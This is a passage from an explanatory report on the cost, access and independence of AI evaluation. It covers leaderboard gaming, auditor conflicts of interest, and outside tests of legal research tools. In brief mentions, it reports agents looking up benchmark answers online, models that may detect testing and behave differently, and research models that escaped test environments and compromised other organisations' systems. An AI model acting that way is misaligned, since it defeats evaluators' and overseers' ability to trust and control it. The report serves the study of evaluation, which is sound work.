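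*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later put the total at about $46,000 for 242 runs, each of one agent on one benchmark. It gives a median cost of roughly $800 for testing an agent on all the benchmarks the paper selected from the leaderboard. The paper used the leaderboard's own runs, after more had been added, so the $46,000 is an update of the earlier total, although Hugging Face describes it as an independent reproduction.

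The cost of running a benchmark depends heavily on the model. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task. On one web browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold got 40% of the tasks right and cost $1,577 to run, while another got 42% right for $171.

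The token bill leaves out some costs. Kapoor and colleagues write that setting up a single benchmark could take a week of someone's time before they built shared software for it. After finding that one scaffold had leaked test data to the agents, they also had to discard results they had paid for.

A single run is often too noisy to rely on. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the full Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

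Evaluators could save money by stopping agents sooner, but the UK government's AI Security Institute found that modest limits on computing make models look less capable than they are. The Remote Labor Index has moved towards larger budgets. In 2025, its agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. For newer models, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a limit of $50 per project, or $150 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its full allowance on all 240 projects, the run would have cost $36,000.

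In the illustration, the cost of running the benchmark depends heavily on the type of test. At HealthBench's rate of up to $300 for 5,000 conversations, testing ten systems on all 500 questions would cost about $300. If the items were agent tasks that cost $50 each per system to run, the total would be $250,000, more than the cost of writing the items.

### Grading the answers

Ten systems that each answer 500 questions produce 5,000 answers. If two experts spend 15 minutes on each answer at $150 an hour, grading costs

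5,000 × 2 × 0.25 × $150 = $375,000.

Testing systems costs more than writing the items, and much of that cost recurs, because each new system adds another $37,500. The number of systems included therefore depends partly on the budget. Guha and colleagues observe that testing only the most popular products keeps costs down, but leaves users of smaller products without information and makes it harder for small companies to show that their products are better.

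The Remote Labor Index uses human graders. Three people assess each project, and each spends an average of 11.4 minutes on it, which comes to about 137 hours of work per system. Grading was quick in 2025 because most of the agents' output had obvious faults, such as corrupt files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as the output improves.

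Most rubric-based benchmarks now use a language model as the grader, which costs far less. Wang and colleagues spent $11.31 using GPT-4.1 to check about 3,500 answers against one criterion each, or about a third of a cent per check. With 15 criteria per question, roughly PLawBench's average, the 5,000 answers in the illustration would need 75,000 checks, which would cost about $250 instead of $375,000.

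Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic grading, which gives one overall judgement, from atomic criteria, which are small yes-or-no questions. They class HealthBench's rubric criteria as atomic. Breaking a judgement into a dozen such questions takes an expert more writing time, but a cheap grader can then answer them for every system.

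Some kinds of work are hard to grade with rubrics. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for individual projects and found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. They went back to asking people whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

Model graders also make mistakes, and a low price doesn't reliably indicate how many. Wang and colleagues compared graders with human experts on answers from three models. GPT-4.1-nano, which cost $0.56 for the whole job, scored o3's answers 14.5 percentage points lower than the experts did, but Grok 4's only 0.7 points lower. A developer who used it could easily conclude that the wrong model was better. A version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.70 and showed almost no bias between the three models.

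An automated grader that works well on current AI systems may fail on later ones. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human graders' results on four older models. The judge then greatly overrated two newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human graders accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when they accepted 8.33%. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human one, so a buyer could use it to choose between products but not to estimate how often either would succeed.

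Experts therefore have to keep checking the grader. In the illustration, having them grade a random tenth of the answers would cost $37,500. Unell and colleagues developed a more efficient way to choose this sample. They draw 20 possible samples at random and measure how closely the automated grader agrees with other models on each. Experts then grade the sample where this agreement is closest to its level across the whole dataset. Over 15 datasets, this reduced the number of expert labels needed by 32.5%. The same saving would cut the $37,500 to about $25,000. Experts would still be needed, and the method could mislead if the other models made the same mistakes as the grader.

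### Smaller samples, shared results and pooled labour

Evaluators can also use fewer items. Hugging Face describes research that cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks shrink much less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5. One method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail do little to separate stronger agents from weaker ones.

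These methods rely on item-level results from earlier systems, so they help little with a new benchmark. They also preserve the ranking better than the details. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the test, a 100-item sample contains about ten of its items, too few to detect most of the failures described in the previous section. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) similarly warns that a partial run can save money while covering the wrong groups of tasks.

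*EarlyEval* keeps all the tasks but stops an agent once its success or failure is predictable. In tests on three agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced the number of steps while preserving success rates and rankings. However, the evaluator doesn't see the rest of each stopped run, which might have shown the agent doing something dangerous.

Sharing results can reduce the cost of evaluation. *Messier* (2026) spent about $10,000 on agent runs and published the results in a common format so that other researchers would not have to repeat them. Hugging Face argues that laboratories, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for almost the same evaluation. However, readers of shared results must trust whoever ran the tests, and the results cannot cover systems released since then.

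Finally, builders can pool labour. Legal professionals contributed tasks to LegalBench, a 2023 benchmark of legal reasoning that Guha also led. Pooling spreads the work over many people and institutions, though they still have to find the time for it. Guha and colleagues concede that benchmarks which rely on collaboration or reuse old data are often narrower and less representative of legal work. Shi and colleagues describe LegalBench's tasks as deliberately simplified and note that it has no detailed rubrics. They were promoting a rival benchmark, but their criticism is consistent with Guha's. Simple tasks are easier for volunteers to supply and for a program to grade, but they are less like the work clients pay lawyers to do.

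### How release changes the sum

An owner who keeps a benchmark private can use the same items again. Once the items are public, contamination can make later scores harder to trust. If a round means testing the systems available at one time, then

cost per usable round = building cost ÷ number of rounds before the items leak.

In the illustration, items that last one round cost $225,000 per round, and items that last four cost $56,250.

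The share of the budget saved by reusing a benchmark's items depends on who does the grading. With human graders at $375,000 a round, using the items for four rounds instead of one lowers the total cost per round from $600,000 to $431,250, or by 28%. With a model as the grader and experts checking a tenth of its work, the total per round falls from about $263,000 to $94,000, or by 64%. Cheaper grading lowers the cost of every round, but a leak then raises costs by a larger proportion, because writing the items makes up most of the budget.

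Guha and colleagues say that public benchmarks have limited use in the longer term. This fits the evidence better than their more pessimistic claim, in the same article, that an organisation which releases a benchmark cannot reuse it and must build a new one each time. Kapoor and colleagues ran their 2025 evaluations on existing public benchmarks and still found large differences between agents. They also found agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving the task, so the risk of leaks is real.

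More than a year after HealthBench was released, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the benchmark's questions and rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The grading used 41,180 criteria, and the researchers did not have to pay physicians to write any of them.

They could also check their grader for free, because OpenAI had released 60,896 grades by physicians along with the benchmark. On a sample of these, they measured the grader's agreement with physicians using macro-F1, which averages the grader's accuracy on criteria the answer met and criteria it did not, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They got 0.707, close to the 0.709 that OpenAI's researchers had reported. This shows that a public benchmark can still save outsiders a great deal of money after its first round, though it doesn't rule out contamination, since Google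 could have trained on HealthBench in the meantime.

The formula also counts only the owner's rounds. Even if a public benchmark is usable for only one round, any number of people can use it in that round, and systems whose training ended before the release cannot have been trained on it. If five teams use the $225,000 benchmark once each, it costs $45,000 per team, which is less than the $56,250 per round that a single owner pays to use it privately four times.

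An owner can also release only part of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues published half of ProfBench and kept the rest private. If the owner in the illustration did the same and the public half leaked after one round, replacing it would cost $112,500 and the other 250 items would still be usable.

Private benchmarks become saturated too. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that replacing them becomes more expensive as AI improves, because fewer people can write questions that the best systems get wrong, and training such people takes years. The argument is theoretical and assumes that the cost of a good question rises faster and faster as systems improve, but ProfBench makes it plausible. Its tasks, which were difficult for the best models of July 2025, each took experts 10 to 20 hours to produce, and tasks equally hard for today's models would probably take longer.

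## Who has the money, the access and the independence to evaluate AI systems?

In the earlier illustration, writing 500 legal questions and paying experts to grade ten systems cost $600,000. A large law firm or a company that sells legal AI could afford that, but neither has much reason to publish what it finds. A university has good reason to publish but would struggle to find the money.

Guha and colleagues compare four groups that could test legal AI on the public's behalf. They rate each group as weak or strong on six decisions every evaluator has to make.

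| Decision | Vendors | Law firms and other buyers | Academics | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to test | Weak: prefer narrow tasks that suit the product | Weak: think of their own needs | Weak: rarely see how lawyers use the tools | Strong: have a duty to the whole public |
| Which items to include | Weak: can choose items the product handles well | Strong: know what real work looks like | Weak: rarely see real work | Weak: lack technical expertise |
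| How to run the test | Weak: can pick a flattering procedure | Strong: can copy real working conditions | Strong: have the technical expertise | Weak: lack technical expertise |
| What to measure | Weak: prefer favourable averages | Strong: care about practical results | Strong: look for failures too | Weak: find legal quality hard to judge |
| Which systems to test | Weak: select in their own interest | Weak: cover only the tools they use | Weak: cannot afford many | Strong: can cover the whole market |
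| What to publish | Weak: have trade secrets to protect | Weak: do not want to help competitors | Weak: release everything, which allows gaming | Strong: have a duty to the public |

Vendors have money and technical skill, but every decision they make in an evaluation is a chance to make their own product look better. Buyers can have a commercial reason to keep their results private. A law firm that knows which tool makes fewer mistakes has an advantage over competing firms, and it would lose that advantage by publishing.

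The table probably overrates buyers. It shows them as strong on half of the six decisions and public bodies as strong on the other half, which makes academics look unnecessary. But Guha and colleagues say elsewhere in the article that few buyers in the legal sector can critically assess performance figures, so it is doubtful that many could design a good test. The last row is also disputable. It counts the academic habit of releasing everything as a weakness because developers can then train on the test, but people who believe that outsiders need public benchmarks would consider that habit a strength.

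Guha and colleagues conclude that the institutions with enough resources and access have conflicts of interest, while those that people might trust lack expertise or money. NIST is a counterexample, since it has tested face recognition for three decades with its own experts and has no product to sell. Guha and colleagues use NIST as a model, but they say that recent government cuts have weakened it, and they doubt that a federal agency could write good tests of state law. Their conclusion therefore describes American legal AI at present, and a larger public budget could change the situation.

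*Gender Shades* shows that two researchers can evaluate companies' AI systems without special access, when anyone can use the programs and the answers are easy to mark. HealthBench shows that even a company with a conflict of interest can help, since OpenAI paid for it and other researchers reused it.

Some academics also have commercial ties, which the table does not include. Christopher Manning, who co-wrote the article, advises companies that work on language models and is a partner in an investment firm. Guha has consulted for Casetext, a legal AI company. Both disclose these ties, which do not make their analysis wrong.

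### Three models for three budgets

Guha and colleagues propose three arrangements rather than recommending a single best evaluator. Each arrangement after the first has roughly a tenth of the funding of the one before.

With the largest budget, one independent institution would choose the tasks, build the tests and publish the results itself, perhaps every year. It would evaluate widely used products as well as unusual designs and open-source systems. NIST could do this if it recovered its funding, and so could a large foundation with an interest in law.

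With a medium budget, an institution could coordinate the work but not carry it out. Guha and colleagues suggest a consortium in which each group makes the decisions it is best at. Public bodies would take the lead in choosing tasks, and academics would set the procedures. Law firms would provide money and legal expertise, and developers technical support. Lawyers who help could earn credit from their bar associations towards compulsory training.

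One inspiration is MLPerf, which academics and large technology companies set up in 2018 to measure how fast computer hardware runs machine learning. The comparison may be optimistic, because competing companies can agree on how to time a chip more easily than lawyers can agree on what makes a brief persuasive. Law firms might also demand exclusive access to the results for a time, so that firms outside the consortium don't benefit without paying, and this would delay the results' release to the public.

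A funder with the smallest budget would give grants for narrow tests, such as whether AI can tell if a lease clause is enforceable. Guha and colleagues would prioritize tools that ordinary people use for problems like eviction, bankruptcy or child custody. A tenant using a chatbot usually has no way to check its advice, whereas a law firm can at least try a product before buying it.

The three budgets have no dollar amounts attached. If the consortium had $600,000, the grant programme would have about $60,000, which at the earlier prices would pay for testing ten systems on 50 questions. With so few questions, a system that scored 80% could easily be ten points better or worse. Small grants can therefore fund tests that identify very bad products, but not tests that reliably rank good ones.

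### How an open leaderboard can favour rich participants

Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by votes anyone can cast, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had benefited from it far more than others.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that

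probability that *i* beats *j* = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The site converts these strengths into scores. A chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 11 points should win slightly less than 52%.

The main complaint is about private testing. Developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and then release the best. Singh and colleagues counted the variants tested this way between January and March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka, and none from academic laboratories.

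Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the variants are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. If the typical error in a score is *s* points, the best of 10 identical variants will score about 1.5*s* too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2*s*.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

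LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them could be chance. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint, since a developer who can keep the luckier score benefits from chance.

LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, and LMArena says the result depended on how much variation they assumed. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. In the part of the ranking where the identical copies landed, 11 points would move a model two or three places. The advantage from luck alone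 is therefore probably small, though it could still decide which model ranks first when the leaders are close.

The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response, a tweet, missed the point. In it, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison saw this as the problem, because the company could discard dozens of worse scores without anyone knowing.

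The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, so smaller developers may well not have known they could.

Large developers also received more data. Each contest sends a user's question to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep the questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka.

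LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.8% it said the paper implied. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models gives 38.6% by the paper's own count.

The questions are useful because users repeat themselves. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they saw in December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. To measure the benefit, they trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. On 500 hard questions taken from the Arena, the versions beat a fixed opponent 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the version trained mostly on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without any.

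LMArena replied that this experiment used a fixed set of questions and a language model as the judge, so it did not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen that set because its rankings closely match the Arena's, but the match may not hold for a model trained specifically to do well on such questions. The experiment makes it likely that the advantage is real, but it does not show how large the advantage is on the site.

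Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. This gave them a motive to criticise the leaderboard, but also data that other outsiders lacked. The audit needed both open data and a participant's access. About 2 million of the contests it studied were public, while the evidence on repeated questions came from 197,217 conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere's own models.

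The criticism led to changes. Under the policy LMArena published on May 27, 2025, if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, the released model's score is provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. The site also promised to list retired models and, from July 2025, to publish all the votes behind the ranking. The policy did not commit LMArena to publishing every variant's score or capping the number of variants, the two changes that would have dealt most directly with private testing. The ten leading models also continued to appear in more contests than most others.

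The site has since become a business. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), it reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 by selling detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other companies. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that in October the site raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and described itself as the neutral third party that the world needs. The site now ranks some of its own customers. This does not show that the rankings favour them, but the site now has the conflict of interest that Guha and colleagues associate with money.

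### When the questions are open but the product is closed

A public benchmark is of little use to outside researchers who cannot get access to the product they want to test. An academic can download a legal benchmark and run it on a general chatbot the same day, but running it on a product such as Harvey, which is sold only to firms, requires a customer's help or the vendor's permission. Testing the language model inside the product is a poor substitute, because the product may also search a private database of cases and check its answers against it.

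Even where anyone can open an account, the company can close it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies, notes that companies can restrict accounts and that many also block certain requests in ways that keep researchers from finding safety problems. Automatic filters can flag honest testing as abuse, because someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a poisoning has to ask it, and the filter processes only the question, not the reason for asking.

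Testers may also face legal claims. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, part of a 2024 US government report, lists claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and getting around a company's technical controls. Some people who commented on the government's plans proposed a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to research into AI risks. NTIA also notes that outside access can expose trade secrets and weaken protections against misuse, and that evaluation data may contain private information. A safe harbour would therefore need conditions that distinguish careful testing from theft.

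In 2026 the idea was advancing as a voluntary promise by companies. In January, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, introduced a framework for good-faith AI research. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a way to give outside researchers legal clarity, including those who study safety and other unexpected behaviour. Companies that dislike scrutiny can decline to adopt the framework, and it doesn't help researchers who test their products. A promise not to sue is also of limited use to researchers if the company closes their accounts.

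The product may also change without notice. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Guha and colleagues cite Llama 4, where the version that Meta entered in the Arena differed from the one it released. An outsider can repeat the same questions every month and look for a change in the score. But with 200 questions and a score near 90%, a change smaller than about six points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

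Evaluators also risk revealing their tests, because a company can record private questions sent to a model on its servers. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from developers as much as developers need security, because otherwise people cannot fully trust the evaluators' independence or results.

### Outside auditors and an unpublished framework

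California and dozens of countries want to make outside audits of AI systems mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. If the companies choose these evaluators themselves, the scrutiny will not be independent.

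The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims already rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, without depending on any one of them. Either arrangement would make it easier for auditors to report unfavorable findings.

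Rules about conflicts of interest can also help, if they are strict enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions do not cover recent employment, past consulting work or pending job offers. They also cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that the company will not invite them back after a harsh report. Even if the forum closed the other gaps, that worry would remain as long as the company decides who gets access.

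The US government has its own evaluation framework but has kept the contents secret. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes it as a security framework for deciding which of the most advanced models companies can release. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to obtain it. The government produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, which revealed little beyond the involvement of two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. In mid-September 2026 the group was still pursuing the case and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases.

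There may be good reasons to hide some test items, for example if they concern weapons. But Truong and colleagues, who favour keeping benchmark content private, want the design to be public. Here outsiders cannot see the design either, so they cannot judge whether the government measures the right things or treats companies equally.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found no qualified evaluator.

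Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access and not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators who follow certain rules. This comes close to the safe harbour that American researchers have asked for, but it covers only the most powerful models and evaluators who meet the company's published criteria. It would probably not help a lawyer who wants to test a research tool.

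Access of this kind does not guarantee useful results, which is the point of the Brookings article's title. An evaluator might spend a week inside a company, run only the tests the company suggested, and report finding no serious problems without saying how thoroughly they had looked. A reader would need to know which model version the evaluator tested, what the tests could have detected, and whether the company could change the report before publication.

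The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could easily happen if a company could cite an auditor's visit as proof of safety.

### The case for a few evaluators with deep access

Despite these problems, a few well-funded evaluators with deep access might find more than many outsiders with public data. Some faults do not show up in a model's answers. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, is concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, meaning that they can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

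Publishing more test questions would not solve this problem and could make it worse if models learned to recognise them. Kale and Bajwa's work on a smaller model supports the case for deeper access, because they needed the model's parameters to investigate why it missed collapsed lungs.

A simple calculation shows when numbers help. Suppose that a fault is visible in a system's answers and that each outsider who looks has a 2% chance of noticing it. If 100 people look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

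1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

A single expert evaluator with a 50% chance of finding the fault would do worse than the outsiders. The calculation overstates the outsiders' chance, though, because people who use the same methods tend to miss the same things. If the fault is visible only inside the model, outsiders have no chance of finding it, however many there are.

Some of the most serious incidents happen before a product goes on sale. *Who checks what AI can do?*, by Holz in *Science*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified these cases. A public benchmark would not have changed that, but an evaluator working inside the companies might have.

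The weakness of this approach is that everyone else has to trust the few evaluators with access. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators depend on developers for access and therefore act as their subordinates. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's science and independence. If an evaluator leaves something out, other outsiders usually lack the data to notice. The Arena's critics, by contrast, could check the operators' statements against about 2 million public contests.

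Deep access also works better in some markets than in others. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, so a few expert teams could plausibly examine every major release. Legal AI has many products, and the right answers vary with local law, so a few teams could not cover the whole market even if every vendor gave them access.

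## What happened when outsiders tested AI in law, medicine and chip design?

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, began selling tools in late 2023 that answer lawyers' questions in prose. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.) A Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database for relevant documents and then has a language model write an answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues point out in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that neither company published evidence for its claim.

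The researchers, most of them at Stanford, could type a question into each product's chat window and read the answer and a list of its source documents, but they could not see which passages the model had received. LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated queries, so the researchers pasted in each question by hand. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes. The first version of the study, in May 2024, therefore covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides written by the company's own lawyers.

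Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers should have tested AI-Assisted Research, which was the right tool for such questions, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also called the comparison with LexisNexis unfair. After the first results came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, and they added it to the study in June.

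The researchers asked each tool 202 questions. Of these, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One question was whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a worker whose disability makes commuting difficult. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that the tools got wrong.

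The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It was hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

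| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The tool that Thomson Reuters had recommended was accurate twice as often as the one it replaced, but also hallucinated twice as often. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI were hallucinations, compared with 44% from AI-Assisted Research and 46% from Ask Practical Law AI.

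Many of the errors were hard to spot because the cited cases were real. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from AI-Assisted Research in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do. In several other answers, the tool gave the opposite of what a court had decided. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and under the grading rules an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement.

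LexisNexis used the first version of the study in its marketing, telling customers in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that Lexis+ AI was accurate at more than three times the rate of its rival. That is true of the rival's Ask Practical Law AI, but Lexis+ AI was accurate at only about one and a half times the rate of the rival's AI-Assisted Research.

### Why 90% and 42% cannot be reconciled

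Thomson Reuters responded to the June results in a post by Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, who wrote that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests. The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford set included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

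Guha and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Stanford study, accept that different questions may explain the gap, but say nobody can know without seeing how Thomson Reuters built its test. They describe the company's figure as a 10% error rate, which is correct only if the company counted every answer as either right or wrong, with no category for incomplete ones.

The published numbers do allow a rough check of Dahn's explanation. Suppose that a share *t* of the Stanford questions resembled the company's own, and that the tool got 90% of those right and a share *r* of the others. Then

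0.90*t* + *r*(1 − *t*) = 0.42.

Even if the tool failed every question unlike those in the company's test, questions like the company's could make up no more than 47% of the Stanford set. If it got 20% of the unlike questions right, they would have to make up over two thirds of the set. But the most obviously artificial questions, those with a false premise or a simple factual answer, make up only 26%, and accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions. The kind of question is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

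Question difficulty could also explain part of the gap. The Stanford researchers deliberately chose hard questions and say their rate is not an estimate for everyday use. Thomson Reuters may also have graded more leniently, for instance by accepting a sound answer with one bad citation. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, complained that nobody had discussed the benefits of answers that contain an error, which suggests he would not treat every such answer as a failure.

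The Stanford researchers have since released half of their questions, with the tools' answers and their own grades, and kept a random half for future tests. A lawyer who thinks they graded too strictly can check the grades against the released answers. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters can check its 90% figure this way. If the company released even 50 of its questions with the answers and grades, outsiders could regrade those answers by the Stanford rules and see how much of the gap came from the grading.

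The results are also getting old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study tested earlier versions of the products. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Westlaw tool, though one brief doesn't show how common such errors are. For general chatbots, *Legal Hallucination* found no consistent fall in the rate of false legal citations across eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. A lawyer choosing a research tool today cannot assume that the 2024 rates still hold, or that newer versions have fixed the problem.

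### Paxton AI's 94%

In July 2024, Paxton AI announced two scores of about 94%, both on public data from Stanford researchers. The first measured the accuracy of its citator, a tool lawyers use to check whether later courts have overturned a case. The company said it tested the citator on 2,400 examples from what it called the "Stanford Casehold benchmark".

*When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) introduced CaseHOLD, a difficult test about what courts decided, and also included a much easier task, saying whether a case was overruled. The task Paxton describes matches the easier one. On that task, a small neural network of a type older than today's language models had already reached an F1 score of 0.91. (F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Paxton's F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.95, so they mostly reflect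 how easy the task is. On a set of cases that its own lawyers had reviewed, Paxton's accuracy was 86%.

The second score, three weeks later, was for questions about case law, such as whether a case exists or which court heard it. Paxton AI drew 200 questions of each of eight kinds. It left out three other kinds in the public file, and the file itself did not contain the six hardest kinds that the benchmark's makers had described. These were the results:

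| Response | Share of 1,600 questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 83.3% |
| False information | 5.3% |
| No answer | 11.4% |

Paxton left the unanswered questions out of its calculation:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + false answers).

Averaged over the eight kinds of question, this gives 93.82%, which became "94%+" in the headline. The calculation tells a lawyer how far to trust an answer once the tool has given one, which is useful to know. But the glossary in the same announcement defines accuracy as the proportion of tasks that the system answers correctly, and by that definition the score is 83.3%. (It would be about 87% if declining to describe a dissent that never existed counted as correct, as Paxton's own task description says it should.)

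Guha and colleagues use Paxton as a warning about easy benchmarks, but they combine its two announcements, quoting the headline of the second and describing the test from the first. Their warning about very simple models applies to the citator score. The problems with the other score are the choice of questions and the formula.

Paxton AI's sales page, *The Leading AI Solution for Attorneys*, cites the 94% figure without mentioning the unanswered questions. The company also said in a press release that the judges of a 2025 legal technology award singled out the figure. Using public data allowed Paxton AI to attach Stanford's name to a weak result.

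Openness also made the weakness easy to find. Paxton published the full breakdown and put the underlying results online, so readers can work out where the 94% came from. Thomson Reuters' 90% may well rest on a better test, but readers don't have the data to check it.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour of delayed treatment makes death more likely. Epic, which sells medical record software to hospitals, built a model into that software to warn staff which patients are at risk. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital. Epic itself reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

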